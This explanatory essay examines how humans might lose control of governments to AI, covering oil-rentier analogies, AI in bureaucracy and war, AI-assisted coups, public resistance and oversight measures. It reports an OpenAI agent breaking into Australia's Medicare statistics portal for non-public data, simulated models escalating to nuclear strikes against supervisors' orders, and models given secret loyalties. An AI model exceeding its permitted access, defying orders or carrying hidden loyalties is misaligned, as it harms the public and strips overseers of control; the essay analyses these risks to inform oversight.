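When workers lose leverage over the budget, it passes to whoever supplies the revenue instead. If workers supplied 6 of every 100 units of revenue and five AI companies supplied the other 94 in equal shares, a strike by half of all workers would cost the state 3 units, while a single company moving abroad would cost it almost 19. The government would therefore still have to please the companies.

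### Governments that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their money from oil and little from their citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states, after the word for someone who lives on rent. Their rulers can keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say in government. The rulers can also pay the army and powerful families to stay loyal.

Researchers have written many hundreds of books and articles on oil and similar resources, according to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. Ross's 2015 review of this research, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, concluded that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer. Since 1960, no authoritarian country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become a democracy. A statistical analysis of 29 studies also found that oil had a negative effect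 on democracy.

Haber and Menaldo challenged this view in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data going back to 1800. They compared each country with its own past, because oil countries might differ from others in ways that also affect their politics. They found no general tendency for resources to block democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they judged that 45 had benefited politically or been unaffected.

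Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that from 1940 to 1980, authoritarian countries with significant oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as those without it. After 1980, those without it did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers. They also object to counting how many oil countries became more democratic without comparing them to countries without oil, which became more democratic faster.

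They explain the change by who received the profits from oil. Foreign companies kept most of them until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts. Oil had little effect on politics until rulers received the money.

The evidence that oil income has helped autocrats since about 1980 is fairly strong, though no one can test this with an experiment. Bad government is unlikely to explain the link by causing oil dependence, because, as Ross points out, companies explore less in badly governed countries. If anything, the data should understate oil's effect.

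The evidence about existing democracies is much weaker. Some studies find that oil makes them more stable, others find no effect, and a few suggest that the effect depends on whether the country was already rich and well governed. Norway was both when it struck oil in 1969. It puts its oil income into a fund now worth around two trillion dollars and limits how much of the fund the government may spend each year. It remains one of the most democratic countries in the world.

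Norway also kept taxing its people heavily, so it shows that a democracy can handle a lot of oil money, but not what happens when a democracy stops needing taxpayers. Kuwait is closer to that situation. Its citizens pay no income tax and receive generous benefits, and they had the most assertive elected parliament in the Gulf. In May 2024, the emir dissolved the parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis stayed comfortable but lost their main means of questioning ministers.

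The Gulf also shows that being needed is not enough to give people political influence. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's population and do almost all of its private-sector work, yet they have next to no say in government. Employers can replace any one of them, and the state can deport those who protest. People are protected when they can act together to withhold something, as European taxpayers could, but these workers mostly can't.

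### Would AI money work like oil money?

The research on oil suggests that the risk depends a lot on who gets the profits. Most income from AI now goes to private companies, as oil income did before the 1970s. A government that taxed those companies moderately, along with everyone else, might change little. The risk would grow if it owned the companies or got most of its revenue from them.

Yet a government would have to collect a large share of AI profits to support people who had lost their wages. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. A household that now pays $10,000 a year in tax might instead receive $30,000 a year from the state. Its members would be better off than with no income, but the government could threaten to cut them off, and they would have no taxes to withhold in response. A partial answer, suggested by Norway's spending rule, is to fix the payments in law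 so that no minister can adjust them for political reasons, though this would work only if the legislature left the law alone.

Countries without large AI companies could lose tax revenue from wages without gaining much from AI, and would have to bargain with foreign companies much as oil-producing countries did in 1950.

In one respect, AI could weaken citizens more than oil has, because oil replaces their taxes but AI could also replace their work. Iran was one of the world's largest oil exporters in 1978, when its oilfield workers went on strike and cut production by more than half. The army declared itself neutral the following February, and the Shah's government fell. If machines had run the oilfields and the army, the Shah would have had the oil money without depending on workers or soldiers.

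This would require AI that could replace nearly everyone who keeps a state running, and no government is close to having that. The oil comparison is good evidence that a government can become less answerable to its citizens when its money comes from other sources. It is weaker evidence about established democracies, and no evidence about a state that doesn't need people at all.

### Native bureaucrats

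People could also lose control of government from within, by leaving more and more of its decisions to AI. Harari gave the 2026 Tanner Lecture at Oxford on this subject. The lecture's published description, reproduced in Video Highlight's *AI has hacked the code of human civilization*, calls AIs "native bureaucrats" that remember every law and transaction far better than any person could.

According to Video Highlight's summary, Harari argues that humans dominate the world because strangers can cooperate on a large scale through systems such as law, finance and religion. Bankers and lawyers have power in these systems through words and records, without needing physical strength. AI is good with words and records, so it can gain power by doing the paperwork in these systems, without having to rebel.

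Critics reply that AI does well only in artificial settings such as chess and would be helpless in a jungle. Harari answers that human intelligence also depends on surroundings that people have built. This is a good answer, since few judges could survive for long in a jungle. But it leaves out that AI, like any clerk, gets an official's power only if somebody grants it.

Albania seemed to do that in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI called Diella, launched earlier that year as an assistant on a government website, as minister for public procurement. Rama promised that it would gradually take over awarding public contracts and end corruption in them. But the presidential decree that appointed the cabinet made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so the legal authority stayed with a person. In December, a court placed the head of the state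 agency that developed Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. If an AI did judge bids, a corrupt official would only need to influence whoever set it up, rather than the panel.

Governments elsewhere have made less of a show of it:

| Government | What AI does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Gave the prime minister second opinions, as he said in August 2025 | Everything |
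| United Arab Emirates | Advises the cabinet, under a plan announced for January 2026 | What to do with the advice |
| US Department of Transportation | Writes first drafts of regulations, under plans that ProPublica reported in January 2026 | Whether to revise and adopt them |
| US Medicare, pilot in six states from January 2026 | Helps contractors judge whether certain treatments are necessary | Any refusal, which a clinician has to make |

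In all of these arrangements, governments let AI help to initiate proposals, in Fama and Jensen's terms, but people still make the final decision to ratify them. This still transfers significant cognitive work to AI, because whoever writes the first draft of a safety rule settles hundreds of details that a busy official may never reconsider. According to ProPublica, the Transportation Department's top lawyer told staff that rules didn't have to be perfect, only "good enough".

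In the Medicare pilot, the incentives matter at least as much as the software. The contractors earn a share of what Medicare saves by not paying for treatment it considers wasteful. A clinician who has to approve refusals all day for a company that profits from them may become less likely to object. We can't tell from the published rules whether this happens, but it would help to know how often clinicians overrule the software and how often patients win on appeal.

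In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues, much more pessimistically, that AI built into the state will escape the law altogether. Courts judge whether a person or company broke a rule, but an autonomous program is neither, and punishment doesn't deter it. States may also come to depend on systems they can't easily remove. Veitch quotes an executive at the data company Palantir, who said in 2021 that it aimed to become "the US government's central operating system".

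The worry about dependence is reasonable, but the legal claim goes too far, because courts can hold a government responsible for the programs it uses, just as they can a company. From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated income averaging to demand money from people on benefits, often wrongly. The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and it had to repay or cancel about A$1.7 billion for more than 400,000 people. Still, it took four years to stop the method, even though it was simple.

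### Decisions in war

An army that waits for a person to approve each shot may lose to one that doesn't. Ships already carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would be too slow. Stock exchanges solved a similar problem by pausing trading for everyone, but no one can impose a pause on both sides of a war.

Rivals also can't easily check whether humans still control each other's weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how Cold War inspectors measured neutron emissions to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical. No such measurement can show whether a person or a program will choose a weapon's targets, so each side may assume that the other has removed its human approvers.

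The American military is building a system to connect its forces, with three parts called sense, make sense and act. AI is mainly meant for the second part, where it sorts incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. Fujimoto and Benz note that the plan includes connecting nuclear command and communications. American policy, as published in 2022, keeps a person in the decision to launch a nuclear missile, but a president with ten minutes to respond would be relying on the system's information.

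In 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only a handful of missiles. An officer who had seen the system work perfectly for years might have trusted it.

Language models may also give bad advice in a crisis. In a 2024 experiment that Fujimoto and Benz describe, five models played national leaders in a simulated world. All of them tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning didn't solve the problem. These models are now old, and a model playing a game may not act as it would with real weapons. The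 results are a good reason not to give such models authority, but they are poor evidence of how often current models would behave this way.

Human approval can become a formality while governments still require it. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system marked as a target in Gaza, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Israel's army disputed this account and said analysts had to check each target independently. If the officers were right, a person still authorised every strike but had little influence over who was killed.

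### When a few people take control

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that control might pass to a few people, rather than to institutions or machines, because a small group could use AI to stage a coup. Like the argument for gradual disempowerment, theirs rests on the premise that rulers have needed other people's cooperation and that AI could replace it. But in a coup somebody intends the result, and the AI does what that person wants.

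Coups have usually needed many helpers, any of whom might refuse. On the night of December 3, 2024, the president of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Some officers stalled or didn't carry out their orders, which obedient robots would not have done. Within hours, 190 legislators got inside and voted to end martial law.

People who help with a plot can also expose it. If each person has a 1% chance of doing so, a plot of ten people has about a 90% chance of staying secret, while a plot of 1,000 has about one chance in 23,000. A group of 1,000 that could replace 990 of its members with software would be much harder to catch.

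Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways people could lose control of government. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with personally loyal AI. Someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which they might pass on to later models they helped build. A few people could have exclusive use of AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

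The first danger depends on robots that can do a soldier's work, and armies in 2026 still consist mostly of people. The other two could arise sooner, since hacking and planning don't require robots. But a group that took over a capital's computers would still face police officers, judges and foreign governments, many with capable AI of their own. The plot becomes far more plausible if the state has already automated its security forces for ordinary reasons such as cost, because gradual disempowerment would then have removed most of the human control that the plotters would need to overcome.

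### Remedies that pull apart

Preventing a coup and preventing AI from taking control sometimes call for opposite measures.

| Measure | Against AI taking control | Against a few people taking control |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the strongest AI in one secure project | Helps, since there are fewer systems to watch and less racing | Makes it worse |
| Give several companies and agencies equally strong AI | May make it worse | Helps |
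| Make AI obey whoever is in charge | Helps | Makes it worse |
| Train AI to refuse unlawful orders | Could make it worse | Helps |
| Have outsiders test AI for hidden aims and loyalties | Helps | Helps |

The hardest conflict is over obedience. Someone who fears a rogue AI wants it to accept every correction from its operators, while someone who fears a coup wants it to refuse orders from a general whose troops are surrounding parliament. A government may also object to a company's software refusing any of its requests. In early 2026, Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded the freedom to use them for any lawful purpose and declared the company a supply chain risk.

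Part of this conflict goes away if an AI can refuse orders without resisting human control. A soldier can refuse to fire without attacking the officer who gave the order. An AI could likewise decline to help with a coup but still let people switch it off or retrain it. The plotters could then try to retrain it until it obeyed, so the safeguard works only if retraining requires the consent of several people who don't answer to the same leader.

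AI systems would also refuse orders differently from soldiers. In South Korea, each officer judged the orders separately, and some obeyed. A thousand copies of one model would probably all refuse or all obey. If they wrongly took a lawful order for a coup, a country could lose its defences at once. If someone found a way to deceive one copy, the same trick would work on the other 999. Using several different models would reduce this risk, and keeping some human soldiers would reduce it further, but the army would be slower and more expensive than a rival's.

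A human power grab could also make it easier for an AI to take control. People who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with weapons and secrets, and they couldn't ask many humans to check it without exposing the plot. If the AI had aims of its own, the plotters would have removed most of the people who might have stopped it.

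## Would people notice the loss, and could they stop it?

Plotters have to keep a coup secret, but gradual disempowerment would happen openly over years, and the people it harmed could object. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that the best-known accounts of gradual disempowerment barely take this into account.

Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms and the one by Kulveit and colleagues both rely on *positive feedback*, in which a change leads to more of the same. For example, a company replaces its clerks with AI, spends the savings on lobbying for looser rules, and then replaces more clerks. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that neither account includes *negative feedback*, in which a change provokes something that opposes it, such as the replaced clerks voting for a party that taxes AI. Without it, society in both accounts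 slides into catastrophe almost unopposed.

This criticism is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who did consider resistance. In their summary, they ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and answer "Not necessarily". But they say little about how people would fight back, and Jedlička is right that this matters in a forecast about whole societies.

### How people might push back

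People act on what they believe about a technology, and those beliefs may be wrong. A sound bank fails if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Jedlička expects beliefs about AI to matter in the same way. Whether the public blames AI for a round of layoffs may matter more than whether AI caused them. Economists can't yet say how much AI has reduced the hiring of young people, but voters may act before the answer is known.

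Beliefs have more effect when people organise around them. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička says the direct impact of such protests was often short-lived. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé thought the farm labourers had more lasting success, because threshing machines didn't return on the old scale. AI also threatens many skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than farm labourers did.

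AI would also have human defenders. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", who depend on AI companies for their living, opposing "anti-AI radicals", who have lost jobs or independence to the technology.

Early choices can also be hard to undo, which economists call *lock-in*. Britain settled a long dispute over the width of railway tracks by law in 1846. The United States had more than 20 widths before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one of them become the standard. A rule that a person must approve certain decisions could last in the same way, but so could a habit of making those decisions without human approval.

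Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, and therefore doubts that disempowerment would be worldwide. Countries differed in a somewhat similar way over nuclear power. Austrians voted in 1978 not to open a finished nuclear plant, while France went on to get roughly two-thirds of its electricity from reactors. But Austria could buy electricity from its neighbours, whereas a country that refused AI might lose industries or wars to countries that adopted it.

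The last group of mechanisms is psychological. Jedlička describes an experiment in which young children became attached within days to robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Adults who grew up with such companions might defend AI fiercely. Others might show *reactance*, an urge to win back a freedom they feel someone is taking away, for example if an AI constantly told them what to eat.

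Several of Jedlička's mechanisms could speed up the loss of control, because lock-in, attachment and a bloc of loyalists would all make AI harder to remove. The mechanisms therefore make the future less predictable, but they don't clearly make it safer.

### Upheaval before the machines arrive

The *technological singularity* is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so fast that it transforms the world. Jedlička's "social singularity" is a break in society that comes from expecting that point, and it could happen before the technological one. Suppose most voters in a country came to believe that AI would take every office job within three years. Unions might strike, and a party might win an election by promising to close data centres, even if AI would never have taken the jobs.

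A prediction of disaster can prove false because it alarms people into preventing the disaster. Expectations can also help make themselves true, as when students stop learning a skill because they expect AI to take it over.

Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance but doesn't estimate how likely it is to succeed. A government that crushed an uprising against AI might strengthen the existing order for decades. Control might also erode slowly for a long time, as the gradual accounts describe, before unrest broke out. A theory that allows for so many outcomes is hard to test, and Jedlička admits that the paper doesn't fully specify how to turn its mechanisms into forecasts.

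### Would resistance come in time?

Kulveit and colleagues reply that resistance would have to work through politics and culture, which AI would already be changing. Companies that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in ways that made them richer still. Governments might also gain enough influence over what people think to make it harder for citizens to organise.

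Companies have started to spend money this way. Leading the Future, a political fund that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million, supports American candidates who favour light regulation of AI. But companies with money to spend don't always get the laws they want. Several large technology companies wanted a ban on state AI laws, but the US Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop the proposal.

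Hollywood's writers won limits on AI in 2023 after a 148-day strike. Studios may not treat AI as a writer or make writers use it. Jedlička cites the strike as an example of resistance. The strike also fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because the writers won while the studios still needed them.

A toy calculation shows how both sides could be right. Suppose people's grievance equals the share of work AI has taken, their leverage equals the share that still needs people, and the pressure they can apply is the product of the two. In the last column, people react to what they expect, so their grievance is 40 percentage points higher than the share AI has taken, up to 100%.

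| Share of work AI has taken | Pressure if people react to losses | Pressure if people react to expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 |

If people react only to losses they have already suffered, they apply little pressure at first, because few are angry, and little at the end, because employers need few of them. If they react to losses they expect, they apply the most pressure while they still have leverage. This is the strongest argument for Jedlička's view. The calculation leaves out voting, which can still work when employers need no workers.

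Jedlička has shown that a smooth decline in human control is only one possibility, and Kulveit and colleagues have shown how resistance could weaken. Neither has shown which would happen faster. If people's leverage does fade, they need to notice early.

### What could people measure?

One useful figure would be the share of consequential decisions that no person reviews. A regulator would first have to define "consequential", perhaps as any decision that can make someone lose a job, a home or more than a certain sum of money.

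Counting approvals would not identify reviewers who approve everything. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into scans, and a bank could similarly plant bad loans among the real proposals. It could then calculate an effective rate of review by multiplying the share of loans that people review by the share of planted loans they catch. If people review 60% of loans and catch 30% of the planted ones, the effective rate is 18%. If the bank then has people review 80% of loans, but the hurried staff catch only 15% of the planted ones, the effective rate falls to 12%, even though the bank can truthfully report that people review a larger share of loans.

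Another test is whether an institution could still run without its AI. Suppose a benefits office decides 20,000 claims a week with AI and could decide 3,000 by hand. A two-week failure would leave 34,000 people waiting. Clearing that backlog at 2,000 extra claims a week would then take 17 weeks. A minister who knew this might hesitate to switch off a faulty system.

British regulators already require banks to set the longest interruption that each important service could tolerate, and to test whether they can stay within it. Regulators could require the same for the loss of an AI supplier. Such tests cost money, and they would show only whether people could stop the AI, because a bank that passes might still accept every recommendation while the AI is running.

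A third measure is how long people take to detect an error and reverse it. An error in Australia in 2026 gave a chance to measure this.

### The Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an online portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents the government gave to parliament.

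| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

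OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it. It emailed the report to an address for tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach about nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

The timeline shows no sign that anyone in Australia noticed the breach before OpenAI reported it. OpenAI found it by reviewing billions of training and testing runs. The delay might have been much longer if the company had not looked or had not told anyone. Any average of detection times is limited because it leaves out errors that nobody has found.

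In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, whose procedures worked for malicious attacks but not for a novel incident like this one. The department recommended that Australia consider making AI companies report such incidents within a fixed time. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and agreed that it should have responded better.

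The breach was minor compared with anything in the accounts of disempowerment, and the agent didn't take over any decision from the government. But it shows that the public may depend on an AI company to learn what the company's own AI has done. The reaction also gives Jedlička some support. Australia now plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

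### Europe's duty of human oversight

Remedies differ in which of the four jobs of control they protect: setting the goal, planning, approving or carrying out. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act mainly protects approval. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, so that people can monitor them, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for the police and border control.

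Article 14 also says that overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may help a little, but even experienced radiologists have followed wrong suggestions from AI. The duty is to ensure that people can overrule a system, so an employer could comply even if its staff hardly ever did.

Article 14 is law, but companies don't have to follow it yet. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July, the European Union moved the date to December 2, 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The EU cited the late arrival of technical standards and national regulators, and the risk of much higher costs.

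Older systems get a further exemption. If a company lawfully sells one copy of its hiring software to a private employer before the deadline, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This spares companies the expense of rebuilding their products, but it also rewards them for selling early.

### Microsoft's draft code

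Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* sets rules for the company's own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes it as a 37-page draft to guide development in 2027 and beyond. The company is asking for comments on the draft. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) notes that it bans certain actions outright.

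Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct puts human control ahead of finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This protects people's power to set the goal and its limits, as well as their power to stop the model.

The Medicare agent had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency before it turned to the portal. Under a rule like Microsoft's, it should have stopped after that failure and reported that it couldn't finish. Agents that follow such a rule would leave some tasks unfinished, including harmless ones. The rule would also have to cover models that a company is still testing, as OpenAI was. And it is easier for Microsoft to write down how a model should behave than to train a model to behave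 that way, or to convince outsiders that it has.

### Limits on capability

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that they suggested measuring capability by *perplexity*, which is based on how well a model predicts text:

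perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. One that always gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5, so a lower number means better prediction.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He argued that using it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Two models could both have a perplexity of 5 even if one had also practised a million programming problems and could do far more.

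Kaplan's objections to the yardstick are serious, but companies could still agree on limits based on several tests, including some that outsiders keep secret until the day of testing. The larger difficulty is that companies that signed would lose business if a rival stayed out.

A limit on capability would give people more time to learn to oversee each generation of AI, but it wouldn't directly protect any of the four jobs. Companies could use that time to hand more decisions to the AI they already had.

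### A British call for agreement

Also on November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

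The compact is only a proposal, and its value depends on the details. A promise to "keep control" might mean only that people set the goals, or it might mean that they approve every important decision. The part about incidents could be the most useful in the near term if it included a reporting deadline. If companies had been required to report incidents within 72 hours of recording them, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach by mid-August. Countries could easily sign a vague compact, but enforcing a deadline would take inspectors and penalties.

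### What the gradual account recommends

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to estimate how much influence people are losing. They also suggest limiting AI's influence directly, with rules that require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict what AI systems may own. Taxes on income from AI could support people and help keep them in important kinds of work. These measures would mean giving up some of the wealth AI could produce, and countries would need to cooperate so that the most permissive one didn't attract all the business.

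Other suggestions would give people more influence. Democratic institutions could work faster, and each person could have an AI delegate to argue for their interests. A tenant's delegate might negotiate with a landlord's software faster than the tenant could. The tenant would still choose the goal but would leave the planning and many of the decisions to the delegate, and would have to trust whoever built it. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, and they don't present any of these suggestions as a solution.

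| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it mainly protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 | Approval and the power to stop | Redesigned systems and skilled reviewers |
| Microsoft's code | Company draft | Goals and the power to stop | Tasks that models leave unfinished |
| Limits on capability | Proposal to AI companies | Time to prepare | Delayed benefits and lost business |
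| Manchester Compact | Proposal to governments | Unclear until there is a text | Inspection and enforcement |
| Limits on AI ownership, taxes and delegates | Proposals by researchers | Goals and some approval | Lost output and international bargaining |

Nothing in the table requires a person to make the plan. Under Article 14, a manager could reject an AI's staffing plan even if nobody at the company knew how to write another. Companies could preserve that skill by having their planners work without AI one day a month, which would take about 5% of their working time.
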